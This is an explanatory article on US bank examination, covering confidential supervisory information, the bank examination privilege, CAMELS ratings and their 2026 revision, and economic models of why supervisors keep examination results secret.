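# Confidential supervisory information and examiner capture in bank supervision

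## How bank examination works and what it keeps secret

In bank supervision, government officials inspect banks from the inside and press them to correct dangerous practices. In the United States these officials, usually called examiners, read a bank's loan files, question its staff and grade its condition. Almost everything they learn and conclude is confidential supervisory information (CSI), which neither the bank nor the agency may freely disclose. Depositors and shareholders do not see the examiners' reports, and a bank that published its own rating would break federal rules.

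People who study the system disagree about the effects of this secrecy. Its defenders hold that bankers would tell examiners far less if their answers could become public. Some critics think secrecy lets examiners go easy on banks. Others, many of them bankers, complain that it lets examiners be too demanding, because they never have to justify their demands in public. The debate now also bears on artificial intelligence, because some proposals would place outside supervisors inside AI companies on similar terms.

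### The agencies and their examiners

Three federal agencies supervise banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, charters and supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and also supervises state-chartered banks that have not joined the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Reserve supervises the state banks that have joined, along with the holding companies that own most American banks. Its Board of Governors in Washington delegates much of the daily work to twelve regional Reserve Banks. A large banking group may well deal with all three agencies, with the Federal Reserve supervising the parent company, the OCC supervising the national bank and the FDIC insuring its deposits.

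Examiners normally conduct an on-site examination of a small bank every 12 months, but they can wait 18 months if the bank is in good condition. The three agencies raised the size limit for the longer cycle from $3 billion to $6 billion in assets in September 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026). The agencies monitor these banks remotely between visits. Before a visit, the examiners ask for documents. On site, they sample loans, check the collateral behind them, test the bank's controls and interview its officers. They discuss their findings with management and then send the board of directors a report of examination.

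Each of the largest banks has a dedicated team of examiners who follow it continuously, often from offices inside its buildings. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, describes frequent exchanges between these teams and bank officials on matters that no statute or regulation mentions. Most of what the examiners tell the bank is not legally binding, but banks usually comply.

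### Why written rules are not enough

Like most regulators, banking regulators write rules and check whether companies obey them. But they most want to limit the risk that a bank will fail, which nobody can measure directly. Tarullo compares this with pollution, where an environmental agency can measure the particles leaving a smokestack. No instrument shows whether a bank has a 1% or a 5% chance of failing. Regulators therefore set limits on things they can observe, mainly capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before they reach depositors. Banks must hold more capital against assets that regulators consider riskier.

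Banks can satisfy such a rule while defeating its purpose. The first international capital standards required capital for a promise to lend only if it ran for more than one year, so banks wrote a great many promises that ran for just under a year. Tarullo notes that the public could not see this happening, but two supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York saw it and reported it. Regulators later imposed capital charges on all committed credit lines. Tarullo now hears of banks that offer formally "uncommitted" lines but informally assure customers that the money will be there. Uncommitted lines do not appear in the banks' formal reports to regulators, so somebody has to be inside the bank to notice them.

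A bank's balance sheet is also opaque. An investor can see how much a bank has lent against commercial property, but not how carefully its loan officers checked the borrowers or what the buildings are worth today. Borrowers may keep up payments on bad loans for years, until a recession. Because a bank's raw material is money, it can move into a new, riskier line of business much faster than a manufacturer could retool a factory.

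Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, shows that a bank can comply with capital rules and still be unsafe. It had put a large share of its deposits into long-dated bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. The capital rules for a bank of its size allowed it to leave those losses out of its regulatory capital until it sold the bonds. At the end of 2022 it reported equity of $15 billion, but by the calculation Tarullo cites, its equity at market prices was minus $3 billion. Its capital ratios were still well above the legal minimum. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on March 9, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Outsiders could see the bond losses in the bank's published accounts, which gave the market value of its holdings, but they could not see how the bank managed the risk or what its examiners thought of how it was doing so.

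Examiners need inside information and the discretion to act on it where no rule applies. How much discretion they need is harder to say, because Congress has never specified how safe supervision should make a bank, and complete safety would leave banks unable to lend. Tarullo proposes that examiners should protect the balance between lending and risk that the written rules already strike, without quietly raising the requirements. The agencies have adopted no such principle, so it is difficult to establish after a bank fails what its examiners should have done.

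This reliance on persuasion is old. When the OCC was founded in the 1860s, its main power over a national bank was to close it, and it could do that only if the bank had broken the law. Examiners who disliked a bank's lending could complain, but closing the bank would often have hurt the local economy more than the bad practice did. Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913 and the FDIC in 1933, but gave the agencies milder powers only later. It let them order banks to stop unsafe practices in 1966 and gave them broad powers to fine banks in 1978. Detailed capital rules followed, starting in the 1980s. The historians Peter Conti-Brown and Sean Vanatta, who spoke at Brookings' *The History of Bank Supervision in America and the Road Ahead* (2025), compared how the Federal Reserve has described its own work over time. Its 1954 description included correcting unsound practices and advising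 small banks, but by 2021 it wrote mainly about checking compliance. Vanatta suggested that what examiners do in private may have changed less than the description.

### What counts as confidential supervisory information

The Federal Reserve defines confidential supervisory information (CSI) in its regulations, which are reproduced in *§ 261.2 Definitions* on eCFR, the government's online code. CSI is nonpublic information that falls under a particular exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, discussed below. It includes anything the Federal Reserve creates or obtains in supervising, investigating or taking enforcement action against an institution, and anything derived from that material. Examination reports, supervisory assessments and letters between examiners and the bank are all CSI. So is any part of a document that would reveal them, no matter who holds it. If a bank treasurer's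 memo about next year's budget includes a paragraph on what the examiners said, that paragraph is CSI.

CSI excludes final enforcement orders and other documents that the law requires the agency to publish. It also excludes documents that a bank prepared for its own business purposes and holds in its own files, if they contain no supervisory material. As a result, when a bank gives an examiner its business plan, the examiner's copy becomes CSI but the bank's copy does not. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026), a law firm's memo, finds the distinction clear enough in cases like this, but much less clear for internal documents in which bank staff discuss a regulatory problem.

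CSI belongs to the agency, even when the bank holds the documents. The bank may use it to run its business and may show it to its own directors and staff. Since the Federal Reserve issued its *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020), the banks it supervises have not needed prior approval to share CSI with consultants and other service providers. Banks still need permission to share it with most other outsiders. These include potential buyers of the bank, companies insuring its directors against lawsuits, and private litigants with a subpoena, according to Community Banking Connections' *Confidential Supervisory Information Disclosure Rules*, which was written for small banks before the 2020 changes.

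The OCC's current rule covers much the same information under the name "nonpublic OCC information." According to the OCC's *Bank Supervision* (2026), a bank needs the agency's approval to disclose this information, with some exceptions, and the rule suggests that a person who leaks it may face criminal penalties. The OCC and the FDIC both proposed looser disclosure rules in summer 2026.

Two other legal rules keep outsiders from getting the material from the agencies. The first is Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act, the 1966 statute that lets anyone request records from a federal agency. The exemption allows an agency to withhold matter contained in, or related to, reports that a supervisory agency prepares or uses on the examination, operation or condition of a financial institution. Courts have read it broadly, and it covers facts as well as opinions. In *Consumers Union v. Heimann*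 (1978), the federal appeals court in Washington applied it to examination records about compliance with a consumer lending law, although these had little to do with whether the banks were sound. Since Congress amended the statute in 2016, however, an agency may withhold exempt records only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if the law prohibits release.

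Exemption 8 applies to requests from the public, but it does not settle whether someone suing a bank can obtain the same records through the court. In litigation, the agency relies on the bank examination privilege, a rule made by judges. The leading case is *In re Subpoena Served upon the Comptroller of the Currency*, which the same appeals court decided in 1992. Shareholders suing a bank holding company had subpoenaed examination records from the OCC and the Federal Reserve. The court accepted the agencies' basic argument, reasoning that supervision is a continuing exchange of comment and response between examiner and bank, and that it works only if both speak openly.

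The privilege has limits, though. It covers the agency's opinions and recommendations and the bank's replies to them, but not purely factual material. A judge can also override it for good cause, after weighing

- how relevant the evidence is;
- whether the litigant could get it elsewhere;
- how serious the case is;
- what part the government plays in it; and
- whether disclosure would make officials timid in future.

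The privilege belongs to the agency, so a bank cannot waive it, even where the examiners' letters would help the bank's defense.

The public can see much of a bank's financial data but very little of its supervisors' opinion of it. Every insured bank files a quarterly report of its balance sheet and income, known as a call report, which anyone can read online. Banks with publicly traded shares also file annual and quarterly reports with securities regulators. The agencies publish the final, legally binding enforcement orders they issue against banks, though they may delay publication if it would seriously threaten the bank's safety. When a failure causes a material loss to the deposit insurance fund, an inspector general must investigate and report on the supervision. Tarullo observes that these reviews had dealt overwhelmingly with small banks until three much larger ones failed in 2023.

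### One finding, from conversation to order

Take an invented national bank with $20 billion in assets and $1.6 billion in equity. It holds $6 billion of bonds with a duration of six years, which means that a rise of one percentage point in interest rates cuts their value by roughly 6%. If rates rise by two points, the loss is

$6 billion × 6 × 0.02 = $720 million,

or nearly half the bank's equity. The bank's interest-rate model nonetheless shows little danger. It assumes that depositors will leave their money in place for years at low interest while the bank earns more on new loans. An OCC examiner discovers that this assumption rests on data from a decade in which rates hardly moved.

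The examiner first raises the weakness in conversation, when only she, her colleagues, the bank's treasurer and the staff who run the model know about it. The model and its results remain the bank's own business records, so the bank may show them to an investor, but it may not tell the investor that an examiner doubts them. If she thinks the weakness is minor, she can leave it as a "supervisory observation." According to the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the board of directors is not expected to see such an observation, and the bank decides what to do about it.

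If the examiner considers the problem serious, the next step is a matter requiring attention (MRA), a confidential written notice directing the bank to correct it. Examiners were using the phrase by 1951, long before the agencies had their modern enforcement powers. The OCC did not release its internal manual on MRAs until August 2026, according to Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026).

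Since November 2, 2026, a joint rule by the OCC (2026) and the FDIC has limited when their examiners may issue a matter requiring attention (MRA). An actual violation of banking law can justify one. Otherwise, the bank's practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudence, and it must either have already materially harmed the bank's finances or be reasonably expected, under current or foreseeable conditions, to materially harm them or put the deposit insurance fund at material risk. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026). The invented bank would probably meet the standard for an MRA. The OCC and FDIC wrote in explaining their rule that a bank's vulnerability to a large rise in interest rates could have justified an MRA throughout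 2022.

The MRA goes to the board of directors, and the bank must act on it. The bank's outside lawyers and auditors may also see it, but shareholders and depositors may not, even a depositor with $50 million in the bank, most of it uninsured. A rival considering buying the bank can examine the bond portfolio and the model, but it cannot ask to see the MRA without the OCC's permission. If the bank is listed, securities law may require it to warn investors that rising rates could hurt it. It then has to describe the danger without revealing that examiners have found fault with how the bank handles it.

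Six months later the bank has changed nothing, and the examiners lower its CAMELS rating, the confidential score from 1 to 5 that sums up its condition. Senior OCC officials review the downgrade, and the FDIC learns of it because it uses the ratings to set deposit insurance premiums. The bank's directors and managers also learn the new score. Outsiders might eventually notice a larger insurance bill in the bank's accounts, but the bank is not allowed to tell them that a downgrade caused it.

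The last step is an enforcement order. The OCC could first try an informal agreement, which would stay confidential. For a formal order based on an unsafe or unsound practice, the 2026 rule requires more than it does for an MRA. Either harm must be "likely" if the practice continues, or material harm must already have happened. The agencies refused to define "likely" as a percentage. Banks often negotiate the order's text in secret and consent to it. When the OCC publishes the order, depositors, shareholders and reporters learn at the same time that the bank must rebuild its interest-rate model, a problem the examiners may have known about for more than a year. The examination report, the MRA and the rating behind the order remain CSI.

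Silicon Valley Bank's real history resembles the first half of this story. When its models gave unfavorable results for interest-rate and liquidity risk, the bank changed the models' assumptions instead of its practices. Tarullo faults the line supervisors for not responding quickly and firmly. The public can read about the episode because the Federal Reserve took the unusual step of releasing many of its supervisory records after the bank failed.

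An examiner may let a weak model pass because she lacks the skill to see what is wrong with it. She may also see the weakness but accept the bank's judgment. This is deference, and it may come from the bank's influence, doubts about her own expertise or pressure within her agency. Capture occurs when the bank's influence causes the regulator's decisions to persistently favor the bank's interest over the public's.

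All of these look alike from outside because no MRA or order ever becomes public. Even the official reviews of the 2023 bank failures often do not settle which one occurred, although the reviewers had access to the confidential files and the examiners. Tarullo writes that on many issues, a reader cannot tell whether an examiner raised the right concern and was overruled.

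## How CAMELS ratings are set and what they trigger

Examiners summarize months of inspection in a CAMELS rating, which consists of six scores for parts of the bank and a seventh, called the composite, for the whole. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which federal and state agencies coordinate their examinations, adopted the system in November 1979 so that they would all grade banks on the same basis. It originally had five parts and was called CAMEL. The council added the sixth, sensitivity to market risk, in December 1996, and the Federal Reserve (1996) applied the new version to the state banks it examines from January 1, 1997. Examiners were still using the 1996 text when the council approved a replacement at the start of December 2026.

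### Six grades and one judgment

Under the FFIEC's *Uniform Financial Institutions Rating System* (1996), examiners grade each of these components from 1 (best) to 5:

- capital adequacy, or whether the bank has enough shareholders' money to absorb losses, given the risks it takes;
- asset quality, mainly how carefully the bank lends, how many of its loans have gone bad and how much it has set aside for them;
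- management, which covers how well directors and executives control risk, obey the law and respond to auditors and examiners;
- earnings, or whether profits are large and steady enough to support the bank and add to its capital;
- liquidity, or whether the bank can meet withdrawals and other payments on time without heavy losses; and
- sensitivity to market risk, which is how badly a change in interest rates, exchange rates or other prices could hurt its earnings or capital.

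The standards vary with the bank. A small lender whose directors follow its business closely can earn a good Management rating with simple controls, while a large trading bank needs elaborate ones. A bank can hold more capital than the law requires and still get a 3 for capital if it takes unusual risks.

Examiners then choose the composite, which has these meanings under the 1996 text:

| Composite | Condition of the bank | Supervisors' response |
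|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sound throughout, with only minor weaknesses | Routine |
| 2 | Basically sound; its managers are able and willing to fix its moderate weaknesses | Informal and limited |
| 3 | Moderate to severe weaknesses, which managers may be unable or unwilling to fix in time; failure unlikely | Extra supervision, possibly with an enforcement action |
| 4 | Serious financial or managerial problems that the bank is not resolving; failure possible | Close attention and usually a formal enforcement order |
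| 5 | Critical problems; the bank needs outside help at once and will probably fail | Continuous attention |

The composite is usually close to the component grades, but it is not their average. If a bank earns a 1 on everything except liquidity, where it gets a 5 because it cannot meet its depositors' withdrawals, the average is (5 × 1 + 5) ÷ 6, or about 1.7. That rounds to a 2, even though the bank could fail within days. The rating definitions generally prevent this, because a bank with a composite of 2 should generally have no component worse than 3, and a bank with a composite of 3 should generally have none worse than 4. Within those limits, examiners decide which components matter most at each bank.

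Under the 1996 text, examiners must give one component, Management, "special consideration" when they set the composite, because a bank's ability to cope with new conditions and products depends on the people running it. They also consider management's ability to control risk when they grade each of the other five components. The council told banks that year that interest-rate risk was not then a significant problem for the industry and that it did not expect examiners to overemphasize the new sixth component.

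Some bankers complained in 1996 that the factors were too subjective. The council replied that "subjectivity and judgment cannot be eliminated" but that experienced examiners could apply the factors reasonably. It did accept a request for more openness with banks, and recommended that the agencies start showing directors their bank's component grades by January 1997. The agencies had not routinely done this before.

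### What a rating changes

The most important threshold on the scale is between 2 and 3. A bank generally counts as "well managed," a status defined in federal law, only if it has a composite of 1 or 2 and a Management grade of at least 2, according to *FFIEC Proposes Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026), a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. A bank with a composite of 2 but a Management grade of 3 therefore does not qualify.

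Losing the status mainly limits growth. Many large banks belong to a financial holding company, a parent that may also own securities and insurance businesses. If its bank is no longer well managed, the parent faces limits on expanding into new activities and may eventually lose its standing as a financial holding company. Regulators refuse some applications to expand by default. Debevoise's *What the FFIEC’s Proposed Revisions to CAMELS Exam Ratings Mean* (2026), another law firm's memo, adds that a poorly rated bank can lose fast-track processing of its applications and face obstacles to acquisitions and to opening branches in new states. A national bank with a composite of 4 or 5 must also notify the OCC before it appoints a director or senior executive.

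Poor ratings raise the cost of deposit insurance too. For a bank that pays premiums on $10 billion, each extra hundredth of a percentage point in the premium rate costs $1 million a year. Ratings also affect how often examiners visit, because a small bank qualifies for the 18-month cycle only if its composite rating is 1 or 2 and it is well managed. When the agencies raised the cycle's size limit in September 2026, they estimated that as many as 188 more banks might qualify (Sanneh 2026, *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle*).

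Enforcement becomes more likely as the composite rating worsens. At a rating of 3, examiners may accept an informal agreement, but at 4 they usually need a formal order.

Ratings may also affect people who borrow from the bank. In its proposal to revise the system, the FFIEC (2026) cited a 2017 study by Kupiec and colleagues, who found that loan growth was substantially lower at banks after a downgrade. They tried to control for other causes, but this is hard because the troubles that lead examiners to downgrade a bank can also lead it to lend less.

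If examiners lower a bank's Management grade from 2 to 3 and the bank drops a planned acquisition as a result, it cannot tell its shareholders why. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CAMELS reform arrives federal regulators propose sweeping supervisory changes* (2026) points out that the bank generally cannot dispute the grade in public either. The rating definitions are public, so bankers who want easier grades have good reason to contest their wording.

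### The 2026 revision

On May 19, 2026, the FFIEC proposed the first rewrite of the CAMELS system in 30 years. The proposal kept the six components and the five-point scale but narrowed the grounds for a bad rating. Bankers had complained that Management counted for too much. The agencies' own analysis of ratings from 2000 to 2025 suggested that Management had influenced composite ratings more than any other component had, particularly in recent years.

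The proposal removed the instruction to give Management special consideration. Under a new test, weak risk management would generally justify a Management grade of 3 or worse only if it resulted in "material financial risk" to the bank. Examiners could still give a 3 without finding such a risk if the bank's financial reports were unreliable, it had failed to safeguard its assets, or it was seriously out of compliance with the law. Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026), also a law firm's memo, counts 38 uses of "material financial risk" in the proposal and none in the 1996 text.

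Examiners would also have fewer factors to consider under Management. The proposal dropped

- the depth of the management team and its plans for succession;
- responsiveness to recommendations from auditors and supervisors;
- willingness to serve the community's legitimate banking needs; and
- the bank's overall performance.

Separate reviews of consumer protection, money-laundering controls and computer systems would affect the ratings only if they revealed a material financial risk, an effect on the bank's overall condition or serious noncompliance. Debevoise notes that such reviews have often led to Management downgrades at financially sound banks, so this limit could matter a great deal. Examiners could go beyond the listed factors only in exceptional circumstances or where business practices had evolved, and they would have to explain why in writing.

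Responsiveness to supervisors is the dropped factor that matters most for examiners' influence. Matters requiring attention (MRAs) are confidential, so a bank that ignores one faces no market reaction. The 1996 text lets examiners count the inaction itself against management, but under the proposal they would normally have to show that the uncorrected problem creates a material financial risk.

On December 4, 2026, the FFIEC (2026) announced that it had completed the new system and recommended that its member agencies adopt it. The announcement repeats the aims of the May proposal but does not give the final wording or indicate whether the new system defines "material financial risk." Comptroller of the Currency Jonathan Gould said the same day that the OCC expected to issue its own proposal shortly and that its examiners would use the existing system until it adopted changes, according to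 Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026). Adoption could take weeks or years. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, the main banking agencies put the 1996 revision into effect within weeks, while the credit union regulator waited until 2021.

### One bank under both texts

Another invented bank has $8 billion in assets and lends mostly to property developers. It has plenty of capital, its profits are high and nearly all its borrowers are paying on time. But its loan officers regularly exceed the bank's own limit on lending to any one developer, its internal auditors are two years behind, and its managers have ignored an MRA about both problems. The examiners give it a 1 for capital and earnings and a 2 for asset quality, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, but they still have to rate Management and assign the composite.

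Under the 1996 text, Management gets a 3 because the controls are unsatisfactory for a bank in this business. The examiners do not have to show that anyone has lost money or is about to. The six grades average (1 + 2 + 3 + 1 + 2 + 2) ÷ 6, or about 1.8. The examiners may still choose a composite of 3, because Management gets special consideration and these managers seem unwilling to fix what is wrong. A more patient team could choose a 2, reasoning that the weaknesses are moderate and the board will deal with them. Either way, the bank no longer counts as well managed, which jeopardizes its parent's plans to expand.

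Under the May proposal, the examiners would first have to decide whether the weak controls result in material financial risk. If they cannot show that, Management and the composite both get a 2, and the bank remains well managed. But they might argue that a few oversized loans to developers already threaten the bank, even though every borrower is paying. Management and the composite could then still get a 3. Because "material financial risk" is undefined, the same facts could lead to either outcome, depending on how the examiners read the phrase.

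The examiners could instead downgrade asset quality to 3 and leave Management at 2, because the proposed standard for a 3 in asset quality includes inadequate lending practices and does not mention material financial risk. This would record the problem, but the bank would keep its well-managed status, which depends only on the Management and composite ratings.

Justifying an MRA might also give examiners much of the argument for a 3, because under the OCC and FDIC's 2026 rule, an MRA about a risky practice depends on material harm too. But the two tests are worded differently, and no agency has explained how they relate.

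*Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* (Campbell, 2026) reports that banks, credit unions and supervisors all objected to the proposal's failure to define the term. The proposal would limit examiners' discretion over what counts as bad management but give them new discretion over what counts as material. Because the ratings are secret, outsiders would find it hard to see whether different teams applied the same standard of materiality.

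### Double counting and late warnings

Gould supported the direction of the May proposal but thought it did too little about "double counting." If examiners give a bank a 3 for asset quality because many of its loans have gone bad, they may also give it a 3 for Management, because good managers would not have made those loans. The same failing then worsens the composite through two ratings. Gould wanted the Management rating to add something that the other ratings do not already show. According to Debevoise, he also said that no single component should disproportionately drive the composite unless there are extenuating circumstances.

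The council had heard a similar complaint in 1996 and rejected it, reasoning that one weakness can harm a bank in several ways. The 2026 proposal moved towards Gould's position by removing most references to management's ability from the other five components and removing the bank's overall performance from Management. Double counting also makes the agencies' statistics harder to interpret. If examiners tend to lower Management whenever anything else goes wrong, Management will closely track the composite even if they give it no extra weight. The figures the council described do not show whether Management has counted for too much.

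Critics of the proposal worry more about timing. Weak management often does its damage before any loss appears. The developers in the example may keep paying for years while property prices rise, and by the time the loans go bad, it will be too late for the bank to lend more carefully. Rossi (2026) argued in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs* that less scrutiny of management would cause regulators to miss clear signs of future trouble. Morgan Lewis describe one comment letter with a related objection, that financial materiality is a lagging indicator and could replace examiners' judgment about what lies ahead.

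The council conceded part of this, writing that banks might neglect controls that no longer affected their ratings and that fixing a risk late could cost them more. It also cited a 2025 study by Correia and colleagues, which found that ratings under the current system had been more informative about bank failure than balance-sheet figures alone. This is a reason to be cautious about removing judgments that can't be made from the balance sheet. But the finding concerns the ratings as a whole and, as the council reports it, does not show that the extra information comes from the Management grade.

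Supporters reply that examiners who focus on policies and paperwork can miss the large financial risks. FDIC chairman Travis Hill said that internal controls would remain relevant under the proposal but that fundamental financial risks would come first. Both sides can cite Silicon Valley Bank. Its bond losses were a material financial risk by any definition, and it also mismanaged its risk models, which nobody could have found on the balance sheet.

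How much the revision weakens early warnings will depend on how examiners interpret "risk." If they can treat a dangerous practice as a material risk before losses appear, they can still act early, but if their superiors or the banks' lawyers insist on waiting for visible financial damage, the rating will often change too late to help.

### The separate ratings for large firms

CAMELS grades apply to the bank itself. The Federal Reserve uses a separate system for holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets. It grades their capital, their liquidity, and their governance and controls, with no composite grade. Until the Federal Reserve changed the system in November 2025, a firm needed a satisfactory grade on all three to count as well managed. A firm can now be deficient on one and keep that status, provided the deficiency is not of the most serious kind. A holding company with sound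 capital and liquidity can therefore have poor controls and still count as well managed.

The parent also needs its banks to be well managed, which depends on their CAMELS ratings. Debevoise therefore describes the CAMELS revision as a necessary complement to the 2025 change.

*Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* (Campbell, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the Federal Reserve rated roughly 80% of banks with more than $100 billion in assets as well managed, a sharp increase from 2024. The new definition of "well managed" would have raised the figure even if no bank had improved. Because each firm's ratings are confidential, the public cannot tell which firms fixed their problems and which were upgraded because of the new definition.

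## The case for keeping examinations private

The banking agencies and the courts that protect their records give two arguments for secrecy. The candor argument is that bankers will admit problems, and examiners will write frankly about them, only if both expect their words to stay private. The run argument is that depositors who learn of a bank's low rating may withdraw their money at once and cause it to fail.

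### The candor argument

Berlin (2015), in *Disclosure of Stress Test Results*, quotes a typical statement by Andrew Hove, then vice chairman of the FDIC. Hove told Congress in 1999 that banks need to know that supervisors will hold their information "in the strictest confidence." The OCC gave the same reason in August 2026, even as it proposed to relax its disclosure rules, describing confidentiality as necessary for a "candid information exchange." The argument has four steps:

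- Examiners cannot find every serious problem themselves, so they depend partly on what bankers tell them.
- Bankers will tell them less if investors, customers or opposing lawyers may read it.
- Examiners will soften their written criticism if they expect outsiders to read it.
- Supervision would lose more from this reticence than the public would gain from reading the reports.

In its 1992 decision on the bank examination privilege, the federal appeals court in Washington wrote that the need for openness between banks and their examiners "could not be met as well" without the privilege (quoted in *Merchants Bank v. Vescio*, D. Vt. 1997). The court was claiming only that supervision would get worse, which a judge can weigh against other interests.

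Examiners depend on bankers' candor even though banks have a legal duty to answer their questions and open their records, because an examiner can compel answers only to the questions she thinks to ask. At the hypothetical bank with the faulty interest-rate model, she could demand the model and its results, but she could hardly order the treasurer to volunteer that he has never trusted its assumption about deposits. Without his help, she might take weeks to find the flaw, or miss it. A banker who expects a hostile reader can also answer every question through a lawyer, giving responses that are accurate but unhelpful.

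Examiners also need to be frank with one another. An examiner may suspect that a chief executive is reckless before she has proof, and her colleagues can check the suspicion only if she records it.

Neither banks nor examiners have ever had a guarantee of secrecy, because judges can override the bank examination privilege. The privilege may not apply when a federal court hears a case under state law, according to *Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn’t Work as Intended*, an article published by the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. In one such case, a federal court in Kentucky applied state law and held that it did not protect FDIC and Federal Reserve examination records. Bankers talk to examiners despite this uncertainty, but their candor may depend on disclosure being rare.

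### Prescott's model of honest reporting

In *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?* (2008), Prescott, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, analyzed the candor argument as a problem of incentives. He argued that publishing supervisory information makes it more expensive for supervisors to collect. He acknowledged that publication also has an obvious benefit, since it would save investors the cost of collecting information that supervisors already spend a great deal to obtain.

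Prescott and Slivinski (2009) explain the reasoning for confidentiality in *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure*. A bank that reports bad news to its supervisor must deal with the supervisor's response. If the supervisor publishes the news, the bank must also bear the market's reaction. A healthy bank has little to fear from either, but a weak bank may withhold bad news, and the supervisor most needs information from weak banks.

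Suppose a bank discovers that some of its loans have gone bad. Telling the examiners would cost it $4 million in extra reserves and tighter controls. If it says nothing, the examiners have a 50% chance of finding the loans anyway, and the bank would then pay the same $4 million plus a $6 million penalty for concealment. If the news becomes public, the bank would lose another $8 million because lenders and investors would charge it more for funding.

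| | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings stay private | $4 million | 50% × ($4 million + $6 million) = $5 million | Reporting, by $1 million |
| Findings are published | $4 million + $8 million = $12 million | 50% × ($4 million + $6 million + $8 million) = $9 million | Hiding, by $3 million |

Publishing examination results leads a previously honest bank to hide loans, even though the loans, the examiners and the penalty are the same. The agency could make the bank honest again by inspecting more closely, but it would have to find hidden loans more than two-thirds of the time instead of half. Prescott and Slivinski conclude that publication either worsens the supervisor's information or makes it more expensive to collect.

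The agency could also raise the penalty for lying. In this example, any penalty above $12 million would make honesty cheaper than lying, even with publication. In *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), the economists Hamid Mehran and Chester Spatt object that Prescott left out the benefits of publication, above all the pressure that informed investors would put on a badly run bank. If those benefits are real, they argue, regulators should publish the information and punish lying more severely.

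Berlin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, doubts that regulators can make penalties very large, because a regulator who wants banks to work well will hesitate to severely damage one for a misleading answer. He adds that if they could, secrecy would be the better policy in his model, since regulators could then get the truth at almost no cost without publishing anything. But in his model investors play no useful part in disciplining banks, so much of the disagreement depends on whether investors would do anything valuable with the reports.

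The example also assumes that if the examiners miss the bad loans, nobody ever learns of them. If the losses are bound to emerge later, the bank will pay the $8 million market cost whether or not it reports them. Reporting then costs $12 million and hiding costs an average of $13 million, so reporting is again cheaper by $1 million. Prescott's argument applies best to problems that might go away, such as a loan to a developer who may still find tenants. It also applies to managers who expect to have left before the loss appears.

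Privacy does not guarantee honesty either. ProMarket's *Fear of Punishment Distorts Bank Financial Reporting* (2022) argues that bank employees who fear punishment by regulators tend to conceal their faulty decisions. In the example, if the examiners' response to an admitted problem costs the bank $7 million instead of $4 million, the bank will keep quiet even though the report is private, because hiding the problem costs an average of only $6.5 million. Severe treatment of admitted problems therefore weakens the incentive for honesty that severe penalties for lying create.

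### Why a bank may not publish its own good rating

A softer rule might forbid the agencies to publish ratings but let each bank choose whether to publish its own. Prescott argued that this would amount to full publication. Suppose investors would value four banks at $100 million, $90 million, $80 million and $70 million if they knew the ratings. Without them, they value each bank at the average, $85 million. The two best banks gain by publishing. Investors then value the remaining two at $75 million each, so the $80 million bank publishes as well. Investors can then infer that the last bank is worth $70 million, even if it publishes nothing.

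Prescott and Slivinski conclude that a supervisor who wants to keep ratings private must forbid every bank to disclose its rating, even a good one. Their argument assumes that banks cannot forge their reports and that investors know every bank has one, both of which are true of CAMELS ratings. This explains why even a bank with a composite rating of 1 may not advertise it, though doing so would harm nobody directly.

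### Paying for candor with leniency

In Prescott's model, bad news and the supervisor's response to it both stay secret. In practice, formal enforcement orders are usually public, and investors may notice when a bank suddenly raises capital or stops paying dividends. In Berlin's model of this situation, a weak bank can either admit its weakness and face an order to raise capital, or pretend to be strong and hope the regulator does not find out.

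Suppose the regulator detects 70% of false claims and can do no more to a lying bank than make it raise the capital it should have had anyway. A weak bank that lies then avoids raising capital 30% of the time, so the regulator must excuse honest weak banks at least 30% of the time to make honesty as attractive as lying. Not acting against a bank known to be weak is called forbearance, and the regulator in the model chooses it without any influence from the bank. Investors know that some banks without new capital are weak banks the regulator has excused, so they charge all banks without new capital more to borrow.

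In this model, a regulator that publishes everything gets no voluntary admissions. It has to inspect every bank, and when an inspection is inconclusive, it makes both strong and weak banks raise capital. Berlin finds that publication is more likely to be the better policy when the regulator's methods are inaccurate. Such a regulator has to forgive the most to get banks' help, even though it might be expected to need that help most. At a detection rate of 40%, it would have to let off 60% of the weak banks that confessed.

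### The run argument

Bankers warned Congress that disclosure could cause bank runs long before economists modeled its effect on candor. In *Consumers Union v. Heimann*, the 1978 decision on Exemption 8, the appeals court noted that witnesses at the hearings on the exemption had stressed the danger to financial institutions.

The argument for confidentiality is that publishing a poor rating could cause a failure that examiners thought unlikely, because a bank owes its depositors money on demand but has lent most of that money for years. Suppose a bank has $1.5 billion in cash, $8.5 billion in loans, $9.2 billion in deposits and $800 million in equity. Examiners lower its composite rating to 3, a grade at which failure is still unlikely. If the rating becomes public and depositors withdraw $5.5 billion, the bank can pay out its cash but must raise another $4 billion by selling loans. If hurried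 buyers pay 80 cents on the dollar, it has to sell $5 billion of loans. The $1 billion loss exceeds its equity, and the bank fails.

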